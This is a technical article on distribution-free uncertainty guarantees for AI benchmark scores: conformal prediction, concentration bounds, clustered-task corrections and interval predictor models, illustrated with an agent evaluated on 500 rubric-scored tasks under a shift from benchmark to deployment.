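# Distribution-free guarantees for AI evaluation scores under distribution shift

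## What a guarantee on an evaluation score says

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators run an AI system on the tasks and report its score. Most readers treat that score as evidence of how the system will perform in deployment, when people use it for their own work. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term external validity for whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones. It also advises evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval.

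The usual error bar depends on assumptions about how scores are distributed, for instance that an average of many scores roughly follows a bell curve. Two families of methods avoid these assumptions. An interval predictor model is a regression that returns a lower and an upper bound instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any predictor to put an interval around its next prediction. Both produce statements such as "with probability at least 90%, the next score lies between these two numbers". How useful such a statement is depends on what the 90% is a percentage of and where the next task comes from.

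### The running example

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out work in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, attempts 500 benchmark tasks, once each. Every task has a rubric: a list of criteria that the agent's work either meets or misses. The score y is the share of rubric points that the agent earns, a number from 0 to 1. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, computes it as

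y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N,

where s_r is 1 if the work meets criterion r and 0 if it does not, and the weights w_r add up to 1. An agent that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75.

The feature x is the base-2 logarithm of the time a skilled human needs for a task, so one unit of x is a doubling of human time. It is the only thing known about a task before the agent attempts it. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers investment banking, law and management consulting with about four criteria per task, experts tagged each task with the time a professional would take. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the time directly where it can. It times software engineers on each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR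 had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate.

Regression means fitting a function f that predicts y from x. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) regressed agents' success on the logarithm of human time in this way, after first turning graded scores into pass or fail with a threshold for each task. The example here keeps the graded score. Since f gives one number for each x and actual scores scatter around that number, a user who wants to know where the next score will fall needs a margin q on either side:

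C(x) = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q].

If f predicts 0.60 for a two-hour task and q is 0.25, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.85.

A task is short if a human needs less than an hour to do it, and long otherwise. The benchmark and the deployment differ as follows.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| Deployment | 20% | 80% |

The predictor f comes from earlier data and owes nothing to these 500 tasks. All 500 can therefore serve as the calibration set, the scored examples that fix the width of the interval. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the score it is meant to contain. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the share of misses they will put up with, and wants

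P(y_new lies in C(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1 the target is 90% coverage.

### Why exchangeability is enough

Data points are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool of tasks, although those are not independent, since each draw changes what is left. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) builds its whole theory on this property, and the central argument requires little more than counting.

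Each of the 500 benchmark tasks has an error |y − f(x)|, and the error on one new task is the 501st. Under exchangeability, if we know the 501 values but not which one belongs to the new task, each is equally likely to be the new one. If no two values tie, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501, so its rank is 451 or lower with probability 451/501, which is 90.02%. A cutoff at rank 450 would fall just short of 90%, at 89.8%.

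The user cannot rank the new error before seeing it, so they sort the 500 known errors from smallest to largest and take the 451st as q. If the new error is no larger than q, at most 450 known errors lie below it and its rank is at most 451. If it is larger than q, at least 451 known errors lie below it and its rank is at least 452. So the new score falls inside the interval exactly when the new error has one of the 451 lowest ranks. Ties can only raise the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows that without ties the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which for n = 500 is 90.2%, just above the 90% target.

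The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of f. A bad predictor makes large errors, so q is large and the interval is wide but still covers. This is an advantage because regressions of AI scores do go wrong. In METR's original curve, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as x grows. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data of 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time are almost equally hard for AI, a flat stretch that the straight line misses. An error bar that assumes a straight line will be wrong too, whereas an interval built from ranks only becomes wider.

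The argument holds only if f treats the calibration tasks and the new task alike. If someone had fitted f to the 500 calibration tasks, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its errors on fresh tasks. The error on the new task would then tend to rank high, and coverage could drop below 90%.

Exchangeability can also fail in less obvious ways. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and results tend to be correlated within a family. A new task from a family that the benchmark lacks is not exchangeable with the old ones, even if it is just as long. Repeated runs of the same task also tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent given human time, about 60% of the pairings of a task with an AI system would show the same result on every run, but in the data 83% do. Running each of the 500 tasks ten times would therefore produce 5,000 scores but far fewer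 than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the next task.

### Three readings of "90% coverage"

The ranking argument guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets and new tasks. If a thousand evaluators each draw their own 500 tasks, build an interval from them and try it on one new task, then on average at least 900 of them will find the new score inside their interval. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and it is what an unqualified "90% coverage" normally means in the literature on conformal prediction.

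An evaluator who has run one benchmark has only one calibration set, though, and may prefer a statement about the coverage that set gives. Its 500 errors determine q, and therefore the share of all future scores that will fall inside the interval, but the evaluator doesn't know that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the draws are independent and there are no ties, the share varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. Here its parameters are 451 and 50, which give a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A little under half of all calibration sets therefore give an interval whose true coverage is below 90%, usually by a point or two.

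An evaluator who finds that too loose can widen the interval to gain confidence. Using the 462nd smallest error as q, instead of the 451st, makes the true coverage at least 90% for 95% of the calibration sets one might draw. More data also helps, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points as a rule of thumb, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

The Beta law requires independent draws; exchangeability alone is not enough. If an evaluator draws 500 calibration tasks at random from a pool of 501 with fixed scores, the draw determines which task is left over, and the interval either covers that task or misses it. Coverage given the calibration set is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though it still averages 90% over draws.

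The strictest reading of the guarantee is that coverage holds separately for every kind of task. Overall coverage does not ensure this. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Intervals that always cover group A and never cover group B have 90% coverage. A milder version of this can happen with the agent. If its scores vary little on short tasks and widely on long ones, a single margin q might cover 97.5% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. With 80% short tasks and 20% long ones, overall coverage is still 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%.

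When there are only a few kinds of task, a simple remedy is to rank the errors within each kind. The 361st smallest of the 400 short-task errors becomes the margin for short tasks, and the 91st smallest of the 100 long-task errors becomes the margin for long tasks. Exchangeability then gives 90% average coverage for each kind, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for any fixed division into groups. However, each margin is based on fewer tasks.

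Dividing the tasks further, until coverage is 90% at every exact value of x, does not give a useful interval. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that exact coverage of this sort is impossible without assumptions about the distribution, and looks for weaker versions that are achievable. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook goes roughly like this. Suppose a method achieved such coverage for every distribution. One of those distributions matches the real one, except that very rarely it produces a task of exactly 133 minutes on which the agent scores exactly 0.07. A benchmark of 500 tasks would almost certainly contain no such task, so the method cannot distinguish the two distributions, yet it must cover 0.07 at 133 minutes with probability 90%. The same argument works for any other score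 and time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interval must therefore be at least 0.9 wide on average, which is too wide to be informative. The result applies to the agent because human time is continuous, and grouping tasks into short and long is a way to avoid it.

### What "distribution-free" leaves assumed

A distribution-free method is valid for any probability distribution of the data, provided a sampling assumption holds. The user does not need to assume a particular shape for the distribution, but must still assume that benchmark and deployment data come from the same distribution.

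*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) puts conformal intervals around a composite score for 50 agents, with a margin calculated from a held-out 30% of the score history. It states the guarantee "under exchangeability", which is a strong condition for scores collected over time. If agents or their users change from month to month, next month's errors may not be interchangeable with last month's.

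Benchmark designers also don't usually draw tasks at random from deployment. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes the tasks in agent benchmarks as a convenience sample. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a valid measure starts with whether the tasks represent real ones, but they then assume this is true so that they can proceed to the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that analyses that don't state their assumptions can be impossible to interpret. Even this wider universe contains only questions similar to the benchmark's, and deployment may include different ones.

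Scores can drop even when the shift is much smaller than the one from benchmark to deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest for agents with 149 teams. In the contest's planning track, the mean score was 11.3 points lower on the private test than on the public one.

In the running example, the benchmark and deployment distributions differ because the mix of tasks differs. Suppose the interval still covers 97.5% of short tasks and 60% of long ones in deployment. With 20% short tasks and 80% long ones, coverage falls to 0.2 × 97.5% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67.5%. The interval then misses about one time in three, although the user asked for one in ten. Users can't see this risk from the pooled figure of 90%. They could see it by sorting the 500 benchmark scores by task length, since about 40 of the 100 long tasks fall outside the interval. But to calculate the drop in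 coverage, they would also need the mix of tasks in deployment, which the benchmark scores do not contain.

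## Choosing which quantity to bound

The interval C(x) in the running example is for the agent's score on the next task. Evaluators also put intervals around two other quantities, and all three kinds of interval look similar in a report. The first quantity is the average score μ = E[y] over the population of tasks that the benchmark represents. The second is the regression function μ(x) = E[y | x], the expected score on tasks of human time x, which the predictor f estimates.

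These quantities serve different decisions. A manager who wants to use the agent's work on one contract without checking it needs to know how low the score on that contract could fall. A buyer choosing between two agents for thousands of tasks needs the averages, because good and bad results will offset each other. A rule such as "give the agent anything a person could do in two hours" depends on μ(x). So does METR's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time.

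*Discriminative Learning of Prediction Intervals* (Rosenfeld, Mansour and Yom-Tov, 2018) distinguishes prediction intervals, which contain future data points, from confidence intervals, which contain parameters such as a mean. As a benchmark grows, a confidence interval for the average shrinks towards a point, but a prediction interval can only shrink to the spread of individual scores. If the agent's average is 0.64 ± 0.06, many of its scores may still lie outside the range from 0.58 to 0.70.

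### The average over a population of tasks

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the average that holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, provided the tasks are independent draws. Write ȳ for the average of n scores. For any λ > 0, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of λn(ȳ − μ) gives

P(ȳ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × (E[e^(λ(y − μ))])ⁿ.

Since y lies in a range of length 1, the expectation on the right is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever the distribution. The whole bound is then e^(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same bound applies to averages that fall too low, so

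P(|ȳ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for t gives the margin

t = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For 500 tasks and α = 0.05 this is √(3.689/1000), or about 0.061. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Exchangeability is not enough here. For example, five hundred copies of one randomly drawn task are exchangeable, but their average score is no more informative than a single score.

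The margin is also wide because it allows for the worst case, in which every score is 0 or 1. If the agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the usual formula based on the central limit theorem gives ±0.026. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound is still distribution-free but uses the observed variance. It gives ±0.060 at a standard deviation of 0.3, which is hardly an improvement, and ±0.047 at 0.2. Newer bounds, which treat the data as a series of bets against a proposed value of the mean, can do better. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared the two kinds in 3,580 paired evaluations and found that the betting bound certified every case that the Bernstein bound did.

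All these intervals treat the 500 tasks as a sample, but sometimes the benchmark itself is of interest, for example when two developers compare results on the same published tasks. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, separates the two targets. If the benchmark is fixed, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so only the variation between runs counts as noise. If the target is a population of tasks, the choice of problems also adds noise. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who found in code evaluation that an interval pooling all runs was about twice as wide as needed for the fixed problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones. Someone planning a deployment normally needs the interval for new problems.

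### Clustered tasks and the dispute over error bars

Benchmark tasks often share a source, such as a code repository, a passage of text or a template. If n tasks come in clusters of m, and two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 repositories, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 2.8, so the 500 tasks carry about as much information as 179 independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality cannot use ρ, which is unknown in practice. Applying it to the 50 repository averages, treated as independent draws, increases the margin from 0.061 to 0.19.

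Miller (2024) applied much of this reasoning to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller proposed treating questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", computing standard errors from the central limit theorem, and correcting them for clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

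Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised benchmarks are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated pass/fail benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with the true success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, nominal 95% CLT intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. When a model passes or fails every question, the CLT interval shrinks to a single point, although n runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3/n. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They accept that CLT intervals are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples.

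The dispute is smaller for clustered data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, Miller's cluster correction also missed its target on small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached its target at every sample size. However, they generated the data from that same model, which favours it. Their alternatives for independent questions assume pass/fail results, so an evaluator with rubric scores has to use one of the bounds for scores between 0 and 1.

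For the agent's 500 tasks, clustering probably matters more than the choice of formula. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell from 99% to 51%, which is 44 points below the nominal level, compared with a shortfall of 2.5 points in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation.

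Clusters are not always this tight. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 repositories, only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results lies between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But a benchmark with so few repositories gives little information about how much repositories differ. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to correct the intervals, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Estimating ρ from other systems' earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly brought coverage back to 94–95%.

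### The expected score at each task length

If x takes only a few values, the regression function is easy to bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality separately at each value. If tasks are sorted only into short and long, the 95% margins are 0.068 for the 400 short tasks and 0.136 for the 100 long ones.

Human time is continuous, however, so almost every x in the benchmark occurs only once. If the agent scores 0.3 on a single task at 133 minutes, we can't tell from the data whether it had bad luck on a kind of task where it usually scores 0.7, or whether it always scores 0.3 at exactly 133 minutes.

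The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook makes this precise. A list of a billion tasks, drawn with their scores from the true distribution, can be treated as a new population. If a benchmark of 500 tasks and one new task are drawn from the list, the chance of a repeat is about 0.01%, so the sample is almost indistinguishable from one drawn from the original distribution. But in the list each x occurs with exactly one score, so the expected score at x is that score. A method that is valid for every distribution must be valid for the list, where it has to cover individual scores. Because samples from the two distributions are almost indistinguishable, it must also cover individual scores under the original distribution. So a distribution-free interval for μ(x) must also be a valid prediction interval for the next score. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches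 the same conclusion for the median score at x, so bounding the median instead of the mean does not avoid the problem.

The result applies when no single x has positive probability and the guarantee must hold for every distribution. It applies even if the guarantee only requires coverage on average over new tasks, rather than at every x separately. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derived how wide the intervals must be for pass/fail outcomes. If the true success probability is 70% at every x and α is 0.1, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.83 for any valid interval, however large the benchmark. Even with a million tasks, an evaluator in this case could not report "70%, give or take a few points" for each x without a further assumption.

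*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the interval can shrink even when x takes more than a few values, depending on the number M of distinct values that account for most of the tasks. If M is much larger than n², repeated values are rare and the interval cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², the best possible width falls in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Repeated values make it possible to separate noise from real differences, and n tasks spread evenly over M values contain about n²/(2M) pairs with the same x. Rounding human time to one of 1,000 values would give the 500 tasks about 125 such pairs. However, these rates omit constants, and with n = 500 and α = 0.1, the constants in Lee and Barber's interval make its margin larger than 1 for any M, so the interval covers the whole scale.

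Knowing the exact distribution of task lengths does not improve Lee and Barber's lower bound, but an assumption about μ(x) itself does. For example, if the expected score changes by at most 0.1 for each doubling of human time, the evaluator can pool tasks of similar length and add a small allowance for the change. The evaluator has to assume the 0.1 limit, because it cannot be established from the scores.

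A user might stop trying to bound the function and ask only that the next score be covered equally well at every task length. Exact coverage at every x forces uselessly wide intervals, so Barber and colleagues examined a weaker demand, 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of tasks. A crude way to meet it is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% when α = 10% and δ = 5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most a tenth of it. For the agent, 99.5% coverage means using the 499th of the 500 sorted errors as the margin, instead of the 451st. Barber and colleagues proved that when x is continuous and the subgroups are arbitrary, no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude one.

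Requiring the guarantee to hold within every subgroup becomes reasonable when the user chooses a simple family of subgroups in advance, such as all ranges of human completion time that contain at least 20% of tasks. For each range that includes the new task, Barber and colleagues' method ranks the errors to get a margin, then uses the largest margin.

These results also show that the band of an interval predictor model bounds outcomes, even when it is described as bounding an unknown function. The band is the narrowest one that contains the observed scores, and its guarantee limits how often a new score falls outside it. Bounding outcomes is the same as bounding a function only if x determines y completely, and human time does not completely determine an agent's score.

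The expected score can lie outside the band everywhere. Suppose that at every task length, an agent scores 0 on 95% of tasks and 1 on the rest. A band containing only 0 has 95% coverage, but the expected score is 0.05 at every x. If scores range from 0 to 1, though, the average distance between the expected score and the band is at most the violation probability.

### Pass/fail scores

Predicting the next score is of little use when the score can only be 0 or 1. If the agent passes 70% of tasks of a given kind, the set {pass} covers the next result with probability 70% and {fail} with probability 30%, so a 90% set must contain both. The interval f(x) ± q has the same problem. If f(x) = 0.7 throughout, the error is 0.3 for a pass and 0.7 for a fail. About 150 of the 500 errors are 0.7, including the 451st smallest, so q is 0.7 and the interval covers the entire scale. Barber points out that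 full knowledge of the distribution would not help, because the outcome itself is uncertain. Marginal coverage allows a method to output {pass} alone on up to a third of such tasks, but if all the tasks are equally risky, the choice among them is arbitrary. A single outcome is enough only where the success rate is at least 90% or at most 10%.

Rubric scores help because they allow partial success, but how much they help depends on how closely the criteria are correlated. If one early mistake makes the agent fail most of the criteria, the scores will still cluster near 0 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between criteria, the design effect makes 20 criteria equivalent to about two independent ones. Partial credit also changes what the score means, since a contract review that earns 75% of the points may be unusable.

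Another remedy is to run each task several times and record the share of passes. This reduces the random variation between runs, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise. It doesn't reduce data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the sample. In an example of Miller's, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

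Agents may gain less than this, since their repeated runs of a task tend to give the same result. In the extreme case, an agent with a 70% success rate always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Each task's share of passes is then 0 or 1, however many runs there are.

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel. Repeated runs are therefore better suited to comparing models than to forecasting results on new tasks. For code generation, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the remaining budget on new problems if more runs would add little.

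The evaluator can also predict the average of a group of tasks. If the agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 20 independently drawn tasks, its average has a 92% chance of falling between 0.55 and 0.85. To calibrate such an interval, the evaluator randomly divides the 500 tasks into 25 groups of 20 and ranks the 25 group errors. The 24th smallest error is the margin for 90% coverage. The interval suits a user who hands over work in batches, but it doesn't show which tasks in a batch will fail.

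### The unit of sampling

Every guarantee of this kind covers only new draws of the unit the evaluator sampled. A single table of scores can involve several units.

| Unit sampled | What a new draw is |
|---|---|
| Runs | Another attempt at the same 500 tasks by the same agent |
| Tasks | Another task from the same population, for the same agent |
| Repositories or other sources | A task from a source that the benchmark did not include |
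| Models | Another model from the same population of models |
| Points in time | The score in another period, if periods are exchangeable |

Testing one agent on 500 tasks gives a sample of 500 tasks but only one agent. The interval therefore does not apply to a different agent, or to the same agent after an update to its model or tools. With α = 0.1, the ranking argument needs at least nine sampled units to produce a finite margin, so a claim about the next model needs scores from at least nine comparable models.

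A benchmark can have many tasks but few independent draws. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. Even if its designers had chosen those 12 at random, Hoeffding's margin for the average score over all repositories, each counted equally, would be 0.39.

The draws must also come from the right population. Suppose the agent's expected score is 0.7 on short tasks and 0.4 on long ones, and its average is 0.64 on the benchmark's mix of tasks and 0.46 on the deployment mix. The interval 0.64 ± 0.061 contains the benchmark average, but its lower end is about 0.12 above the deployment average.

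## Building an interval predictor model

The interval f(x) ± q in the running example needs a predictor f fitted to other data. An interval predictor model doesn't need one, because a single fit to the 500 benchmark tasks gives both the centre and the width of the band. The guarantee comes from the same 500 tasks. In *Interval predictor models*, Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009) worked out how to fit the band and how to bound the violation probability, the chance that a new data point falls outside it.

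### From basis functions to a band

The evaluator starts by choosing p basis functions φ₁(x), …, φ_p(x), which are fixed functions of the input x. The functions 1 and x give a straight line, and adding x² gives a parabola. In *Application of Interval Predictor Models to Space Radiation Shielding*, Crespo, Kenny and colleagues used radial basis functions, each of which depends only on the distance between x and a chosen centre.

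Ordinary regression predicts with a sum of basis functions multiplied by coefficients, θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_pφ_p(x), and looks for the single best list of coefficients θ = (θ₁, …, θ_p). An interval predictor model keeps a set of such lists. Its interval at x contains every value this sum takes as θ ranges over the set.

The true relationship does not have to belong to the family of functions. In an example from Campi and colleagues, the data follow y = x(1 + |x|) for x between −1 and 1, and the model consists of the lines y = θx with θ between 1 and 2. No single line matches the data, but the band the lines cover contains every data point.

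The simplest set to compute with is a ball: all coefficient lists within a distance R of a centre c. Campi and colleagues also add an error term that can take any value from −γ to γ. Moving θ by a distance of at most R changes the output by at most R‖φ(x)‖, where ‖φ(x)‖ is the square root of φ₁(x)² + … + φ_p(x)². Writing c·φ(x) for c₁φ₁(x) + … + c_pφ_p(x), the interval is

C(x) = [c·φ(x) − R‖φ(x)‖ − γ, c·φ(x) + R‖φ(x)‖ + γ].

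The fit then finds the narrowest band that contains all N data points:

minimise wR + γ over c, R ≥ 0 and γ ≥ 0,

subject to |y_i − c·φ(x_i)| ≤ R‖φ(x_i)‖ + γ for i = 1, …, N.

If the weight w is the average of ‖φ(x)‖, the objective is the average half-width of the band. Each constraint stands for two inequalities, both linear in the unknowns because ‖φ(x_i)‖ is a known number. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of data points.

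### The shape of the coefficient set

The shape of the set controls how the width can vary with x. A ball has one radius for all coefficients. In 2016, Luis Crespo, Sean Kenny and Daniel Giesy proposed a box, in which each coefficient has its own lower and upper limit. An ellipsoid, which Campi and colleagues also treat, can be stretched in any direction. In the table, s_j is half the distance between coefficient j's limits in the box, and S is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid.

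| Coefficient set | Half-width at x | Type of problem | Number of unknowns d | d for a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single point, constant margin | γ | Linear program | p + 1 | 3 |
| Ball | R‖φ(x)‖ + γ | Linear program | p + 2 | 4 |
| Box | s₁\|φ₁(x)\| + … + s_p\|φ_p(x)\| | Linear program | 2p | 4 |
| Ellipsoid | √(φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)) + γ | Semidefinite program | p(p + 3)/2 + 1 | 6 |

A semidefinite program is still convex, so any weighted average of two admissible solutions is admissible and every local minimum is a global minimum. However, it takes longer to solve than a linear program, and d grows with the square of p.

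With the basis functions 1 and x, a ball or a box always gives a band that is narrowest at x = 0. Since x is the logarithm of human time, x = 0 means one minute if the evaluator measures time in minutes and one hour if in hours, so the choice of unit affects the band. If the agent's scores vary more on longer tasks, the evaluator should choose the unit so that x = 0 falls at the shortest tasks. An ellipsoid can put the narrowest point anywhere. In *Interval Predictor Models for Robust System Identification*, Crespo, Kenny and colleagues allow even more general shapes and let the user set their complexity.

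The output of all these models is linear in the coefficients, but a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so fitting a network whose interval contains the data is not a convex problem. One approach trains the network to minimise its largest error instead of its average squared error, then uses that largest error as the margin above and below each prediction.

*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) avoids the non-convex fit by starting from a trained network, letting some of its weights vary, and approximating the effect of small weight changes as linear. A linear program then finds how much each weight must vary for the predictions to contain the data. Varying the weights lets the interval width depend on the input, whereas the width would be constant if only the output varied. Lützow and colleagues warn that letting too many quantities vary can reduce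 coverage through overfitting.

### Why a few tasks fix the band

The simplest case ignores task length. The narrowest interval that contains 500 scores runs from the lowest to the highest. A 501st score falls outside it only if it is the lowest or highest of all 501, which has probability 2/501 if the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties. The other 498 benchmark scores don't affect the interval.

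The scenario approach extends this reasoning to any convex fit. Each data point is a "scenario" that imposes a constraint. A support point is a data point whose removal would allow a narrower band. A convex problem with d unknowns has at most d support points, however many data points there are.

The proof uses Helly's theorem: if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. Each data point defines the convex set of bands that contain it, and the bands narrower than the optimum form one more convex set. The optimal band is in every data point's set, so any d + 1 of those sets have it in common. If there were more than d support points, any d data points would leave out at least one, so some band narrower than the optimum would contain all d. By Helly's theorem, some narrower band would then contain every data point, which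 is impossible because the optimum is the narrowest band that does.

The average violation probability follows from a short argument. Imagine fitting the band to all N benchmark tasks and the new one together. If the new task lies outside the band fitted to the other N, removing it from the joint fit changes the result, so it is a support point of that fit. At most d of the N + 1 tasks are support points, and under exchangeability the new task is equally likely to be any of the N + 1. Writing V for the violation probability, we get

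E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1).

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, derive the same bound from conformal prediction.

For a bound that holds with high confidence, instead of on average, Campi and colleagues give a counting argument for independent data. At most d points determine the band, so N points can produce at most C(N, d) different bands, where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d points out of N. Suppose one of these candidates has a violation probability above ε. It can be the fitted band only if the other N − d points all happen to fall inside it, which has probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d). Hence

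P(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

For d = 3 and N = 500 there are 20.7 million candidates, but the second factor shrinks so fast that V is below 4.2% with 99% confidence. A small d limits overfitting in this way. A curve with 500 coefficients could pass through all 500 scores with a band of zero width, but d would then be 501 and the bound on the average would be 501/501, or 100%, which guarantees nothing.

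Adding up the candidates in this way overstates the risk. In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved a sharper bound for convex problems with a unique solution:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i).

The right side is a binomial tail, the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 3 and N = 500, this probability falls to 1% at ε = 1.7%.

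### The agent's band

For the agent, take a straight centre line a + bx and a constant half-width h:

minimise h subject to −h ≤ y_i − a − bx_i ≤ h for i = 1, …, 500.

The unknowns are a, b and h, so d = 3. The violation probability is at most 3/501, or about 0.6%, on average, and is below about 1.7% with 99% confidence. Typically, two tasks lie on one edge of the band and a third, whose length is between theirs, lies on the other. These three tasks determine the line and the width. The evaluator can cut off any part of the band below 0 or above 1 without losing coverage.

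The user asked for 90% coverage and gets more than 99% on average, but the band is wide. Suppose 499 of the 500 scores fill a band of half-width 0.25 around a line, so that at a medium task length they run from 0.45 to 0.95. The remaining task has that length, and the agent scores 0 on it because its browser crashed. The narrowest band that contains all 500 scores has a half-width of 0.475, and its interval at that length runs from 0 to 0.95.

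Ordinary benchmark results can widen the band as much as a crash can. If the agent scores 1 on two tasks and 0 on a task of intermediate length, the line must pass within h of all three scores. This requires h to be at least 0.5, so the band covers the whole scale. With 500 tasks, many agents will produce this pattern.

The binomial tail also requires independent tasks. In the earlier example of 50 repositories with ten tasks each, the evaluator can treat each repository as one scenario, whose constraint is that all ten scores lie in the band. The problem is still convex and the band is the same, but N is now 50. The probability that a new repository contains any task outside the band is at most 3/51, or 5.9%, on average, and at most about 16% with 99% confidence.

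### Discarding tasks to narrow the band

The evaluator can get a narrower band by leaving some tasks out of the fit. Campi and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated points, about 2% of which were outliers. Discarding the ten points whose removal narrowed the band most reduced their measure of width by 83%, but lowered the coverage they could guarantee with 99% confidence from 93.5% to 86.4%.

The cost in coverage depends on how the evaluator picks the tasks. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, analyse a fixed rule: fit the band, remove all d support points, fit again, and repeat. Removing k points in this way gives

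P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) and E[V] ≤ (k + d)/(N + 1).

For the agent, 15 rounds remove 45 tasks. The final band depends only on those 45 tasks and the three that support it, so the earlier argument about averages applies with 48 in place of 3. A new task can fall outside the band only if it would be one of the 48 in a joint run on all 501 tasks. The average violation probability is therefore at most 48/501, or 9.6%. A sixteenth round would raise the bound to 51/501, just over 10%.

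With 99% confidence, the violation probability after 15 rounds is below about 13%. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence that it is below 10% can discard only 30 tasks.

A batch usually contains ordinary tasks as well as outliers. In the browser crash example, the first round removes the crashed task and two tasks from the opposite edge. The half-width drops from 0.475 to about 0.25, and the remaining rounds reduce it slightly more.

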